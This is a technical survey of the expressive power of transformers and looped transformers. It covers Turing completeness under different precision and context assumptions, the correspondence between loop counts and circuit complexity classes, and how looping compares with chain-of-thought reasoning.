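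Each token a transformer writes adds one position to its memory, provided that attention can reach it. Writing tokens can therefore restore unbounded memory, as can letting numbers gain digits while the program runs, but padding can't if its length is chosen in advance. Most published proofs of Turing completeness for transformers use written tokens, so they concern the loop that generates tokens rather than the loop over layers inside a universal transformer.

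### A Turing machine in three decoder layers

In *Attention is Turing Complete*, Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic (2021) give the full version of their 2019 proof that transformers are Turing complete. Their model has one encoder layer, which reads the input, and three decoder layers with separate weights, and it does not loop over these layers. The decoder produces one output at a time, using all its earlier outputs, and each of these steps simulates one step of a Turing machine.

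An output records the machine's internal state, the symbol under the head and the previous move. It doesn't contain the tape, so the decoder reconstructs the cell it needs from the history of the run:

1. The first layer applies the machine's rule, which gives the new state, the symbol to write and the move, +1 or −1.
2. The second layer attends equally to all steps so far and averages their moves. The sum of the moves is the head's position, so the average is that position divided by the number of steps.
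3. The third layer finds the last step at which the head was on the cell it is about to read, and copies the symbol that the machine wrote then. If the head has never been there, the cell is blank. (While the machine is still reading its input, the decoder takes the symbol from the encoder instead.)

For the search in the third layer, let c(j) be the head's cell at step j. At step i, the layer picks the earlier or current step j with the smallest value of

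|(c(i+1) − c(j)) / ((i+1)(j+1)) + 1 / (3(i+1)²(j+1)²)|.

When c(j) is the right cell, the first term is zero, leaving only the small second term, which is smallest for the most recent visit. Suppose the head has passed through cells 0, 1, 2 and 3 at steps 0 to 3 and now returns to cell 2. The values for the four steps are about 0.521, 0.130, 0.002 and 0.061, so the layer correctly selects step 2.

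When i and j are close, the second term shrinks in proportion to the inverse fourth power of the running time. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic it rounds to zero after about 60 steps, so the layer can no longer distinguish recent visits to the same cell. Pérez and colleagues avoid this by using exact fractions. They also show that about log T bits of precision are enough for T steps, so any single run needs only finite precision, but no fixed precision is enough for all runs.

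They conclude that the transformer isn't Turing complete with fixed precision. Position codes can then take only finitely many values, so adding them amounts to using a larger alphabet. Without position codes, attention computes averages that depend only on the proportions of the symbols, so the model gives the same answer for aabb and aaabbb.

This reasoning extends to loops in depth because it holds layer by layer. Suppose a universal transformer's rounded position codes repeat every four positions, and consider the inputs 1000 and 10001000. Each combination of symbol and code makes up the same share of both inputs. Matching positions therefore have equal vectors after any number of loops, and a halting rule based on those vectors stops both runs at the same loop with the same answer. This transformer therefore cannot compute whether the number of ones is odd or even, which differs between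 the two inputs. The argument requires each position to attend to the whole input and the feed-forward step to process each position separately. It can fail if the model uses convolutions or causal attention, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

Pérez and colleagues write that their theorem doesn't contradict the claim of Dehghani and colleagues. They read the 2018 paper as assuming fixed precision, while their own theorem allows unlimited precision. On that reading, the universal transformer's "sufficient memory" has to come from additional positions.

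### Fixed precision and a longer context

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) keeps the precision and the number of parameters constant and lets the context window grow. The transformer simulates a *Post machine*, which keeps its data in a queue, removing symbols from the front and adding symbols to the back. The queue stores a Turing machine's tape as if the tape's ends were joined to form a circle.

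Each written token contains a tape symbol and the machine's internal state. If the tape has s cells, the window is s tokens long. To produce the next token, the model uses attention to read the symbol from the oldest token in the window and takes the state from the newest. A feed-forward step applies the machine's rule, and the oldest token drops out of the window. One layer with one attention head is enough. Li and Wang prove that models with a window proportional to s(n) solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with tape proportional to s(n).

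The simulation is slow because the queue may have to go all the way round for each step of the Turing machine. With 1,000 cells and a million steps, it takes on the order of a billion tokens. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces the number of tokens per step from about s, the number of cells, to s^c, where more heads or layers allow a smaller c. With c = 1/3, the same run takes on the order of ten million tokens.

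*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) extends this construction to looped models. The transformer runs L loops for every token it writes, and each loop performs one step of the queue machine. Both the window and the number of tokens shrink by a factor of L. Total memory stays about the same because each position stores separate keys and values for each loop, so s/L positions with L stores each still hold about s cells.

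The total number of tokens in the construction also still grows in proportion to the machine's running time, because the theorem limits L to roughly the number of tokens per machine step that the unlooped version needs. Zhou and Lu assume that the input is already in the right stores, and they don't count the work of loading it. Their result shows that loops can replace much of the written computation, but it doesn't give unlimited memory to a model that loops without writing tokens.

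### One model or a family of models

*Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) argues that many of these proofs don't establish Turing completeness. By its standard, for every Turing machine there must be one fixed system that handles inputs of all lengths. The system consists of a transformer with a fixed window and fixed precision, a rule for choosing tokens, and a method for deciding which text the transformer sees. If the window or the precision grows, the proof describes a family of models. The paper compares this with Boolean circuits, each of which accepts inputs of only one length. No single circuit is universal, even though a suitable series of circuits can solve any solvable problem.

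They put looped transformers in the same category, because longer inputs need a longer window even when the model writes no tokens. Their table of earlier proofs lists the universal transformer as having unbounded precision and a window that grows as the model writes, though they note that the 2018 paper states no bound. This listing fits the 2018 paper poorly, since its argument doesn't involve the decoder, which writes the tokens, and Pérez and colleagues took it to assume fixed precision. Dehghani and colleagues specified so little in that paper that both readings are possible.

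The constructions differ a good deal in what has to change with size. In the table below, n is the input length, T the running time and s the number of tape cells.

| Construction | What repeats | Bits per number or position | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBLEQ transformer | loops in depth | log n per position | n |
| Pérez and colleagues | decoder steps | log T per number | n + T |
| Li and Wang | written tokens | constant | s |
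| Zhou and Lu | L loops per token | constant per number | s / L |
| Universal transformer with convolution | loops in depth | constant | n, or s with padding |

The SUBLEQ transformer needs a wider block, and so different weights, when its memory grows. Li and Wang change only the position code, which has to mark the token at the far end of the window. In the convolutional loop, only the number of positions changes. It seems reasonable to count that loop as a single model rather than a family, since a Turing machine also handles longer inputs with the same rules and more tape. But a Turing machine can add tape during a run, whereas the loop has to finish with the positions it started with. Its memory is therefore proportional to its input and padding, so even as a single model it is not Turing complete.

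In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) also accept that no ordinary transformer with finitely many layers and a finite context can be strictly universal. They build a family of transformers in which the number of layers grows with running time and the context grows with memory. Looping removes the need for more layers, but the context must still grow. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove that a single transformer of constant size can compute any computable function with the right prompt, but they also acknowledge that practical models have bounded context windows.

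Cui and colleagues also study what a fixed transformer can compute with different ways of managing its text. If the system replaces old text with a short summary whenever the window is full, it has constant memory and can't even check binary additions of arbitrary length. If it instead treats its text as a queue, removing one token and appending another at each step, its memory is proportional to the input. Even with a window of two tokens, this queue system has the same power as the convolutional loop without padding, and in both, memory stays at its initial size. Schuurmans and colleagues showed in 2024 that a queue system becomes Turing complete if it may append two tokens at a time, because the queue can then grow.

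### Do the impossibility proofs cover loops in depth?

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves limits for one fixed transformer that writes tokens and uses softmax attention. With finite precision, it can't reproduce any Turing machine whose answer keeps changing as part of the input repeats. Addition is an example, since every further "+1" in 1 + 1 + 1 + … changes the sum. The rounded position codes eventually repeat, and attention weights can become so small that they round to zero. In 16-bit arithmetic, evenly spread attention weights round to zero at about 34 million tokens. Li and Wang avoid the theorem by adjusting the position code to the size of the memory.

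A looped language model with a constant number of loops unrolls into an ordinary fixed transformer, so the theorem applies to it if the rest of the architecture matches. The theorem doesn't directly cover models whose loop count grows with the input, but the nDb-bit limit rules out Turing completeness for them when the precision and the number of positions are fixed.

Rounding can also help. If a wrong address scores 20 below the right one, its unnormalized softmax weight is about two billionths of the right one's. If the arithmetic rounds this to zero before adding up the weights, the lookup is exact, however many positions there are. Zhou and Lu similarly get exact selection from softmax with a constant number of bits by specifying how the arithmetic works.

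Qiao and colleagues also prove that fixed, finite-precision transformers become Turing complete as part of an agent whose external memory can grow. They tested such a system on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operators. GLM4.5-air solved 72.9% in a single response and 83.4% as an agent that did one operation at a time. This comparison measures error rates on short problems and doesn't test the theorem.

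For unlimited precision, their main result bounds the effect of changing one token other than the last. In a transformer with L layers and n tokens, the output changes by at most

C (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where C depends on the model. The attention scores of a fixed model are bounded, so no token can receive more than a constant divided by n of the attention, and each further layer adds at most a factor of ln n. As inputs get longer, the effect shrinks towards zero. The model therefore can't keep a fixed margin between the right next token and the others on tasks where one symbol matters, such as arithmetic. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether a transformer of this kind with unlimited precision is Turing complete without any such condition. The construction of Pérez and colleagues isn't a counterexample, because hard attention can put all its weight on one position at any length.

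The bound depends on L staying constant. In a looped model, L is the number of layers in the block times the number of loops. With a million tokens, and ignoring C, the formula gives 0.5 for six layers and about 7 for seven, which is too large to guarantee a small effect. A loop can also amplify a faint signal. If a block doubles a small difference on each loop, then after 20 loops a difference of one millionth grows to about 1. A looped transformer with enough precision and a loop count that grows with the input may therefore keep the margin that Qiao and colleagues rule out for a fixed number of layers.

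## How much can be computed in a given number of loops?

A looped transformer runs its loops one after another, but within each loop it processes all positions at the same time. The number of loops a problem needs therefore depends on how many of its steps can run in parallel. Theorists measure this with Boolean circuits, and for transformers with enough padding they have found an exact match between loops and circuit depth.

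### Circuits as a measure of parallel time

A *Boolean circuit* is a network of gates with no cycles, where each gate computes a simple function of bits such as AND, OR or NOT. The circuit's *size* is its number of gates, and its *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so depth measures running time given enough parallel hardware, and size measures how much hardware that takes.

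A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each length n. The classes below allow only circuits whose size is polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵ but not 2ⁿ. We write log^d n for (log n)^d, so for n = 1,000, log n is about 10 and log² n is about 100.

- AC^d contains the problems that circuits of depth proportional to log^d n can solve with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs. AC⁰, with constant depth, includes adding two binary numbers. A carry reaches a digit if both numbers have a 1 at some lower digit and at least one of them has a 1 at every digit in between, and a circuit can check all the lower digits at once.
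- TC^d adds threshold gates, which output 1 when at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. TC⁰ includes parity, because the number of ones is odd if, for some odd k, it is at least k but not at least k + 1. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that parity is not in AC⁰.
- NC contains everything in AC^d or TC^d for any d, which means the problems that parallel hardware of polynomial size can solve in time log^d n. One example is *graph connectivity*, deciding whether a path leads from one node of a graph to another.
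- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. An example is deciding whether a fact follows from a list of rules of the form "if A and B, then C". Each deduction may depend on the one before, and nobody knows how to do them all quickly in parallel.

A circuit of depth proportional to log n can replace a threshold gate, so TC^d lies inside AC^(d+1).

### Why a fixed number of layers stays within TC⁰

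*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines how circuits can imitate a transformer layer by layer. In an attention layer, each position computes a weighted average over n positions. If every number has about log n bits, threshold gates can add n such numbers in constant depth, because adding is a form of counting. The feed-forward step also takes constant depth. A transformer with L layers therefore becomes a circuit of depth proportional to L. Since L doesn't grow with n, the whole model is in TC⁰.

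If the model stores each number in a fixed number of bits, it can compute only functions in AC⁰. A fixed number of bits can't hold a count that grows with the input, so the model can't compute parity for inputs of every length.

A transformer that loops a constant number of times is still within TC⁰. This includes a single pass of Ouro, which loops at most four times.

### What ten loops can do for a thousand symbols

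Some problems that seem to need one step per symbol can be solved in about log n loops, where n is the number of symbols in the input. *Regular languages* are the sets of strings that a machine with finitely many internal states can recognize in one pass. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that, for any regular language, a looped transformer with one fixed set of weights can recognize it in about log₂ n loops.

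The method treats each symbol as a function that turns the machine's current state into its next state. For parity, a 0 keeps the state and a 1 flips it. Two neighbouring functions combine into one, and the result is the same whichever neighbours combine first. For a string of 1,024 symbols, the 1,024 functions become 512 after one round, 256 after two and one after ten. Applying that last function to the starting state gives the final state.

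The construction loops a block of eight layers and then applies nine more. For 1,024 symbols, it runs the block for ten rounds, so it uses 89 layers of computation. Much of the block's computation is division and remainder calculations that determine which positions to combine next. If each layer has its own weights, those weights can encode which positions to combine, and the construction needs only four layers per round plus five others, or 45 in total.

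By the same count, an ordinary transformer with 32 layers can run six rounds, which is enough for 64 symbols. (The paper's introduction gives 107 symbols, but a string of that length needs seven rounds and 33 layers.) A fixed number of layers can therefore be enough in practice, even for a problem that it can't solve at every length.

For graph connectivity, Merrill and Sabharwal use *repeated squaring*. Let B(i, j) be 1 if the model has found a path from node i to node j. At the start, B(i, j) is 1 only if the graph has an edge from i to j or if i = j. Each loop then does two things:

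1. For all triples of nodes, C(i, k, j) := B(i, k) AND B(k, j).
2. For all pairs of nodes, B(i, j) := 1 if C(i, k, j) = 1 for at least one k.

If B covers all paths of up to 8 edges, the next loop joins pairs of them at every possible midpoint k and so covers all paths of up to 16. In a graph with 1,000 nodes, the shortest path between two nodes has at most 999 edges. Nine doublings cover 512 edges and ten cover 1,024, so ten loops are enough. Each loop takes two layers, so ten loops take 20, and the layers before and after the loop add 18 more, for a total of 38.

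This speed requires a great deal of parallel hardware. Circuit depth measures how long the computation takes, but leaves out most of the work done in parallel. The graph takes up n² positions, one for each possible edge, and the triples need another n³ positions of padding, which is a billion for a graph with 1,000 nodes. If every position attends to every other, a single layer makes about 10¹⁸ comparisons. An ordinary program can search the same graph in about a million steps by reading each possible edge once.

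Merrill and Sabharwal also tested the link between depth and input length by training ordinary transformers to multiply sequences of permutations of five objects, a hard regular-language problem. For each depth, they took the best of several training runs and recorded the longest sequence on which accuracy was still at least 95%. Each doubling of that length required about 4.8 more layers. When they fixed the depth at six layers and varied the width, their fitted line showed that doubling the width added only about seven tokens to that length. The depth these trained models needed therefore grew roughly as the theory predicts, although they did not share weights between layers.

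### An exact match between loops and circuits

The argument for TC⁰ gives only an upper limit. To solve every problem in the class, a transformer also needs enough positions, because a circuit in TC⁰ may have n⁵ gates, while an attention layer on n tokens makes only n² comparisons. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) added blank positions, called padding, to the input. With n^k blanks, there is one for every way of choosing k of the original tokens, just as the connectivity program has one for every triple of nodes. They proved that transformers with polynomial padding and a fixed number of layers solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, and that with log^d n loops they solve exactly those in TC^d.

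Their proofs assume numbers with about log n bits and *average hard attention*, which divides all the weight equally among the best matches. Svete, Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Exact Expressive Power of Fixed-Precision Looped Padded Transformers*, then covered constant precision, with a width that grows like log n. Svete and colleagues bring these cases together in their 2026 paper. With polynomial padding, log^d n loops give

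- exactly AC^d if precision is constant, and
- exactly TC^d if precision grows at least like log n.

"Exactly" means that models of this type can solve every problem in the class and no problem outside it. The only other condition is that the width times the precision is at least proportional to log n, so that each position can hold a distinct label.

Once a model meets this condition, more width doesn't move it to a larger class. A transformer with constant precision stays within AC^d even if its width grows like n³, while one with log n bits of precision reaches TC^d with constant width. Raising precision from log n to n bits doesn't enlarge the class either. Since TC^d lies inside AC^(d+1), a model with constant precision can match one with log n bits by running about log n times as many loops.

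Softmax and average hard attention also give the same classes. Softmax can imitate hard attention using rounding, as in the previous section, if its scores become sharper as n grows. Svete and colleagues leave open whether a softmax transformer with the same parameters at every length can do as well.

Svete and colleagues' results also depend on how the model does arithmetic. They use fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point, and they warn that the results, especially the upper limits, may not hold for floating-point numbers, the usual format for neural networks. With constant precision, the position codes must also supply the results of divisions that the transformer can't carry out. Polynomial padding is enough to reach the full classes, and they conjecture that models of modest size can't reach them without it, but nobody knows the smallest amount that would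 be enough.

### Where the match comes from, and who builds the models

The upper limit follows from stacking circuits. A constant-depth circuit can simulate one pass through the looped block, so r copies in a row can simulate r loops. With log^d n loops, the stack has depth proportional to log^d n and still has polynomial size. It uses AND, OR and NOT gates if precision is constant, and also threshold gates if precision grows.

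For the other direction, the transformer simulates a circuit. It receives a description of the circuit, stores the gates in its padding and, after about log n loops of preparation, evaluates one level of gates per loop. This does not yet explain where the description comes from.

*Uniformity* conditions limit how much information a designer can build into a family of circuits or models. Without such a condition, even AC⁰ contains the undecidable halting problem from the first section, because each circuit can store the answer for its own input length.

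Svete and colleagues rule this out by requiring *L-uniformity*, which means that a Turing machine with working memory proportional to log n, enough for a few counters and pointers, must be able to write out the model for length n. *FO-uniformity* is stricter and requires a first-order logic formula to specify which gates are connected. A *fully uniform* transformer uses the same weights at every length.

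For models with at least log n loops, the first two conditions lead to the same classes. A machine with log n bits of memory has only polynomially many possible configurations, and its run is a path through the graph of these configurations. Finding where the path ends is a connectivity problem, which log n loops can solve. The transformer can therefore compute the circuit's description before evaluating the circuit. At growing precision, even a fully uniform transformer with average hard attention has the full power of TC^d. As far as anyone knows, a constant number of loops is too few to compute the description, so the choice of uniformity condition may still matter in that case.

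*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) drops the uniformity requirement and lets the width grow polynomially. It finds the same correspondence, with log^d n loops giving the non-uniform versions of AC^d and TC^d.

### Does sharing weights have a cost?

Weight tying does not reduce what a transformer can compute by this measure. Svete and colleagues note that their results also hold for transformers with log^d n layers that each have their own weights, as long as the same kind of small-memory machine can write out all the weights.

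Looping may have a drawback when the task is to approximate a continuous function rather than compute an exact answer. Xu and Sato (2025), in *On Expressive Power of Looped Transformers*, consider continuous functions that turn N tokens, each with d numbers between 0 and 1, into N new tokens. For these functions, reordering the input tokens reorders the outputs in the same way. One looped layer of fixed width can approximate any such function, with an average error that shrinks as the number of loops r grows.

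Their construction divides the space of inputs into small cubes with sides of length δ and treats all inputs in a cube alike. It gives each token a number that identifies both the token and the sequence it belongs to, then goes through all the possible numbers, one per loop, to find the right output. This takes

r = 1/δ + 2(1/δ)^((N+1)d) + N

loops. For two tokens with one number each and δ = 0.1, that is 2,012 loops. For ten such tokens it is about 200 billion. The number of weights stays the same, but the number of bits in them grows in proportion to (1/δ)^((N+1)d), because the weights have to store a table of the function's values. Precision is again doing much of the work.

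The error also depends on how abruptly the function changes. Xu and Sato say that for ordinary transformers, it's enough to know how much the output changes when the whole sequence changes slightly. Their bound for looped transformers adds two terms, which measure how much a token's output changes when only the other tokens change and when only the token itself changes.

The paper attributes the extra terms to the shared feed-forward layer. If three consecutive entries in the table should produce 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the largest jump between neighbours is 0.6, so the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most 0.6. This is an upper bound for one construction, so it doesn't prove that every layer with shared weights must make such errors.

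The remedy is to multiply the feed-forward layer's output by a scale that depends on the loop number. The layer can then reproduce every entry exactly. In the example, a running total could start at 0.2, and the first loop could add 0.1 and the second 0.6. Each input receives only the additions up to its own entry.

A separate scale for every loop would make the number of parameters grow with the loop count. In practice, Xu and Sato therefore use a small network that computes the scales from the loop number. They tested it on *edit distance*, the minimum total weight of the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another. With 100 loops, it raised accuracy on the longer problems from 47.7% to 88.3%. The effect on Sudoku was small and inconsistent, with accuracy rising from 87.9% to 90.2% with 32 loops but falling from 65.6% to 62.0% with 16. Using the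 small network may also make it harder to run a model for more loops than in training, because the network was not trained to produce scales for those later loops.

### Polynomially many loops, and what remains unproved

If the number of loops can be any polynomial in n, the models solve exactly the problems in P. The stacking argument gives circuits of polynomial size and depth, which an ordinary computer can build and evaluate in polynomial time. Conversely, every problem in P has a uniform family of polynomial-size circuits, and the transformer can evaluate them level by level. Precision no longer affects which problems the models can solve, because the bound is still polynomial after adding the factor of log n needed to replace threshold gates.

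The upper bound of P also limits search. Sudoku on grids of arbitrary size is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no looped transformer with polynomially many loops and polynomial padding can solve every grid. Turkcan's backtracking program is exempt from this limit only because its grid always has 81 squares. As grids get larger, the number of loops backtracking needs can grow exponentially.

The exact matches between loops and complexity classes are theorems, but most claims that more loops give more power depend on conjectures. As Kolaitis and Sengupta point out, nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P. Padded transformers with a fixed number of layers and log n bits of precision might therefore be able to solve every problem in P, though few experts would expect this.

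Several of these limits depend on unproven conjectures. These transformers can't decide connectivity if TC⁰ doesn't contain it, and they can't recognize some regular languages if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the class of circuits with depth proportional to log n whose gates have at most two inputs. If NC is smaller than P, log^d n loops can't handle every chain of deductions. Nobody has proved that AC^d is smaller than TC^d for any d of 1 or more either, so higher precision might not help once a model has log n loops.

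With constant precision, looping provably adds computational power. A model with log n loops can compute parity by combining bits in pairs, but a model with a constant number of loops can't, because parity isn't in AC⁰.

The table assumes polynomial padding and enough bits at each position to label it, and the loop budgets leave out constant factors.

| Loop budget | Precision | Class | Example of a problem in the class |
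|---|---|---|---|
| constant | constant | AC⁰ | adding two binary numbers |
| constant | log n or more | TC⁰ | parity |
| log n (about 10 for n = 1,000) | constant | AC¹ | graph connectivity |
| log n | log n or more | TC¹ | multiplying n integer matrices |
| log^d n (about 100 for n = 1,000 and d = 2) | constant | AC^d | evaluating an AND/OR/NOT circuit of depth log^d n |
| log^d n | log n or more | TC^d | the same with threshold gates |
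| any fixed power of log n | constant or growing | NC | all of the above |
| any polynomial in n | constant or growing | P | deducing a fact from if-then rules |

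## How does looping compare with writing out reasoning steps?

Looping and writing out reasoning steps both add serial computation. Each written token passes on only a few bits and lengthens the model's memory, while each loop updates the vectors at all positions and leaves the memory the same size.

A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so a chain of 1,000 tokens holds at most about 15,600 bits. A single position that stores 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, although a trained model probably uses only a small part of that. The model also stores keys and values for each written token, but it can recompute them from the text, so they add no information.

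### One formula, evaluated both ways

A formula of AND and OR gates can form a balanced tree with 1,024 input bits, called leaves. The first level has 512 gates, each combining two leaves. The second has 256, and so on up to a single gate at level ten, for a total of 1,023 gates.

A model that writes its steps can evaluate one gate per token. Attention looks up the gate's two inputs among the leaves and the tokens written so far, the feed-forward step applies the gate, and the model writes the result as a 0 or a 1. The last of the 1,023 tokens is the answer.

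A looped model can use one blank position per gate to store the gate's type and the addresses of its two inputs. In each loop, the model looks up every gate's inputs and recomputes its value. After one loop, the 512 gates on the first level have the correct values. Higher gates may still have wrong values, but later loops overwrite them, and after ten loops the top gate has the answer.

A version with eight leaves is short enough to write out:

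((1 AND 0) OR (1 AND 1)) AND ((0 OR 1) AND (0 OR 0)).

The model that writes out its steps produces seven tokens: 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. The looped model computes the first four values in its first loop, the next two in its second, and the final 0 in its third.

For the large formula, ten loops replace 1,023 rounds of writing but require more computation in total. Each loop updates the vectors at all 2,047 positions for leaves and gates, so ten loops update 20,470 vectors. The writing model processes each leaf and token once, or about 2,000 vectors. In their formal comparison of the two methods, Xu and Sato argue that one loop need not take much longer than one written step. A written step spends much of its time fetching stored keys and values, which leaves the processor's arithmetic units underused.

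The advantage also depends on the shape of the formula. If every gate combines one new leaf with the result of the previous gate, the formula has 1,023 levels, and evaluating it level by level takes as many loops as writing out the steps takes tokens. Combining neighbouring gates in pairs, as in the fast method for parity, reduces the number of loops to about ten. Nobody knows a similar shortcut that works for every circuit.

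### Turning written steps into loops

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, prove that loops can reproduce a chain of thought one step at a time. They start with an ordinary transformer that reads n tokens and writes m more, always choosing the token with the highest score. Their looped transformer reads the same n tokens followed by m blanks, and after m loops it gives the same final token. Each loop has four stages:

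1. A copy of the original layers computes the scores for the next token.
2. Extra feed-forward layers find the highest score and produce the embedding of that token, which is the vector the original model would read next.
3. An attention head copies this embedding one position to the right, into the next blank.
4. A loop counter shows which positions are already final, and the block restores their old values. Blanks further to the right may contain meaningless values, but later loops overwrite them.

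The block needs a constant number of extra layers and heads. It also needs to be slightly wider, because each position stores three binary numbers: its own address, its left neighbour's address and the loop counter. If the input and chain total 4,000 tokens, each number takes 12 bits, which adds 36 dimensions per position. The extra width grows with log(n + m), so longer chains need a slightly wider model.

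The network in the proof finds the highest score by comparing every pair of tokens, so the width of the feed-forward layers that do this grows with the square of the vocabulary size. With 50,000 tokens, that is 2.5 billion units. The theorem doesn't reflect this growth because it treats the vocabulary size as a constant, which suits a small set of symbols better than a real language model.

The construction doesn't save any steps either. Only one position makes lasting progress in each loop, so the formula with 1,023 gates would take 1,023 loops. The theorem shows that loops can match any greedy written reasoning in the same number of steps. The looped model needs a parallel method, like the one for the balanced formula, to finish in fewer steps.

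### Looped blocks and deeper stacks

Saunshi and colleagues instead compared a block of k layers looped L times with an ordinary stack of kL layers, which does the same amount of computation but has L times as many layer weights. They trained both kinds of model on three artificial tasks to give answers without written steps.

In the first task, the model adds 32 three-digit numbers. In the second, it starts at the last letter of a 256-letter sequence, finds the previous occurrence of that letter, moves to the letter after it, and repeats this until it has made 32 hops. In the third, it evaluates chains of arithmetic definitions modulo 7.

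| Task | One layer, run once | One layer, looped | Separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 0.0% | 99.6% (12 loops) | 100.0% (12 layers) |
| 32 hops | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 loops) | 99.6% (6 layers) |
| Arithmetic definitions | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 loops) | 73.2% (8 layers) |

The looped layer almost matches the full stack on all three tasks, so they need depth but not many different weights. For addition, Saunshi and colleagues report the best of three training runs because they wanted to know what the models can achieve rather than how reliably they learn.

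Saunshi and colleagues also trained language models on 250 billion tokens of text. A 12-layer block looped twice predicted text less well than a 24-layer stack and scored lower on factual questions that it had to answer from memory (9.3% against 11.2%), but it did better on mathematical word problems (34.3% against 29.3%). They conclude that looping favours reasoning over memorization.

The detailed scores support only part of that conclusion. On the reasoning primitives tests, a four-layer block looped six times averaged 56.9%, against 47.5% for the 24-layer stack. Nearly all of this lead came from questions that require one lookup, such as "a=1, b=2, c=6, b=?". The looped model scored 88% on the code version of these questions and 90% on the maths version, while the stack scored 71% and 73%. On questions that require two successive lookups, such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?", the looped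 model scored 24.8% on both versions, and the stack scored 24.2% and 22.3%. Every model scored below 4% on MultiArith, a set of word problems that need several operations.

A transformer can get some of the benefit of looping without strict weight tying. Saunshi and colleagues trained a 24-layer stack with a penalty that pushed successive four-layer blocks towards similar weights. It predicted text as well as an ordinary stack and scored 36.4% on word problems, compared with 29.3% for the ordinary stack. Both stacks use the same amount of computation per token, so the gain must come from how the penalty changes what the model learns.

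### When loops need fewer steps

Xu and Sato generalize the formula example to any computation that splits into nodes, where each node combines the results of earlier ones. A model that writes out its steps needs tokens in proportion to the number of nodes, while a looped model needs loops in proportion to the depth, which is the length of the longest chain of nodes where each depends on the one before.

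Both constructions use numbers with about log n bits and allow a separate model for each input length. The looped one also needs far more weights. Its hidden vectors hold the results of many nodes side by side, and its feed-forward layer has a separate part for every node. For the formula, that means 1,023 small gate networks, while the writing model reuses a single one. (The version with one blank position per gate avoids this by storing the wiring in the input.)

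These constructions show how many steps are enough, but they don't prove that written reasoning needs more steps than looping. To compare the two methods, Xu and Sato use the circuit classes from the previous section. With log n loops, a model can solve everything in TC¹, but with log n written tokens it stays within TC⁰, because a short text has few possible versions. For example, ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1 form only 1,024 sequences, and a shallow circuit can check all of them at once to find the one the model would write. More generally, a model that writes log^k n tokens stays within TC^(k−1), one class below what it can reach with the same number of loops. Loops are therefore strictly more powerful at these numbers of steps if the two classes differ, which nobody has proved. With polynomially many steps, either method can solve every problem in P.

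Trained models followed the same pattern in Xu and Sato's experiments. On a task that combines a sequence of 64 group elements, looped models reached 100% accuracy with six loops, while models that wrote out their steps reached 0.8% with 16 steps and 100% with 32. For paths in 32-node graphs, six loops gave 99.0%, compared with 88.2% for 32 written steps and 100% for 64. On arithmetic expressions, four loops gave 99.4% and 64 written steps gave 82.5%, but Xu and Sato list two problem sizes for that task, so these results may come from expressions of different lengths. The models that wrote out their steps learned from the steps of explicit algorithms, and some of the looped models were trained with a curriculum, so the results also reflect differences in training.

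### What random sampling adds

The theorem of Saunshi and colleagues assumes that the model writing out its steps always picks the highest-scoring token. Language models often choose tokens at random instead, weighted by score, which lets them run randomized algorithms. A loop has no such source of randomness. In Xu and Sato's definition, a looped model may choose its output tokens at random, but its computation between them is deterministic.

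The main example is counting the solutions of a formula made of ANDs joined by OR, such as (x AND y) OR (NOT x AND z). Four of the eight possible settings of x, y and z make this formula true. With 100 variables, there are too many settings to check one by one. A randomized algorithm can estimate the total by sampling settings that satisfy at least one of the ANDs and correcting for those that satisfy several. It runs in polynomial time and, with high probability, comes within any chosen percentage of the right answer. Nobody knows a deterministic algorithm that achieves this accuracy in polynomial time.

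Xu and Sato prove that written reasoning can solve some approximate counting problems that looped models can't, even with polynomially many loops. They assume that some such problems have fast randomized algorithms but no fast deterministic ones. This is doubtful, because many complexity theorists expect that deterministic algorithms can replace randomized ones with only a polynomial slowdown, which would remove the advantage. The advantage also comes from randomness rather than from writing out steps, since a looped model that received random bits in its padding could run the same algorithms.

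For now, though, sampling gives written reasoning a practical advantage on such problems. When Xu and Sato trained models to produce random valid colourings of a graph, the model that wrote sampled steps came closer to giving every colouring the same probability, while the looped model concentrated its outputs on a smaller set.

### Running longer does not add memory

Written tokens also help when a computation has to remember more and more. Zhang (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers*, examines loops that keep only a few vectors, called slots, from one loop to the next. Such a model can reread the input at each loop but can't modify it. With s slots, d numbers per slot and p bits per number, a Turing machine can simulate T loops with working memory proportional to

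s d p + log n + log T.

Going from a thousand loops to a million adds only about ten bits to the last term, because the loop counter gets longer. So if the slots hold only a power of log n bits in total, the model can't solve the hardest problems in P under a standard assumption, while a polynomially long chain of thought can. The result doesn't apply to ordinary looped transformers, which keep a vector for every position.

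Zhang tested this with a task in which a model follows several chains of pointers through 16 cells at once. With fewer slots than chains, accuracy averaged 4.1% over ten training runs. A loop that kept a vector for each cell averaged 99.9% with two, four or eight chains. Each slot could hold more than one chain's position, so the theorem's limit doesn't directly explain why the small models failed. Some of the larger models also failed to train, even though they had enough slots.

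### Exchanging tokens for loops

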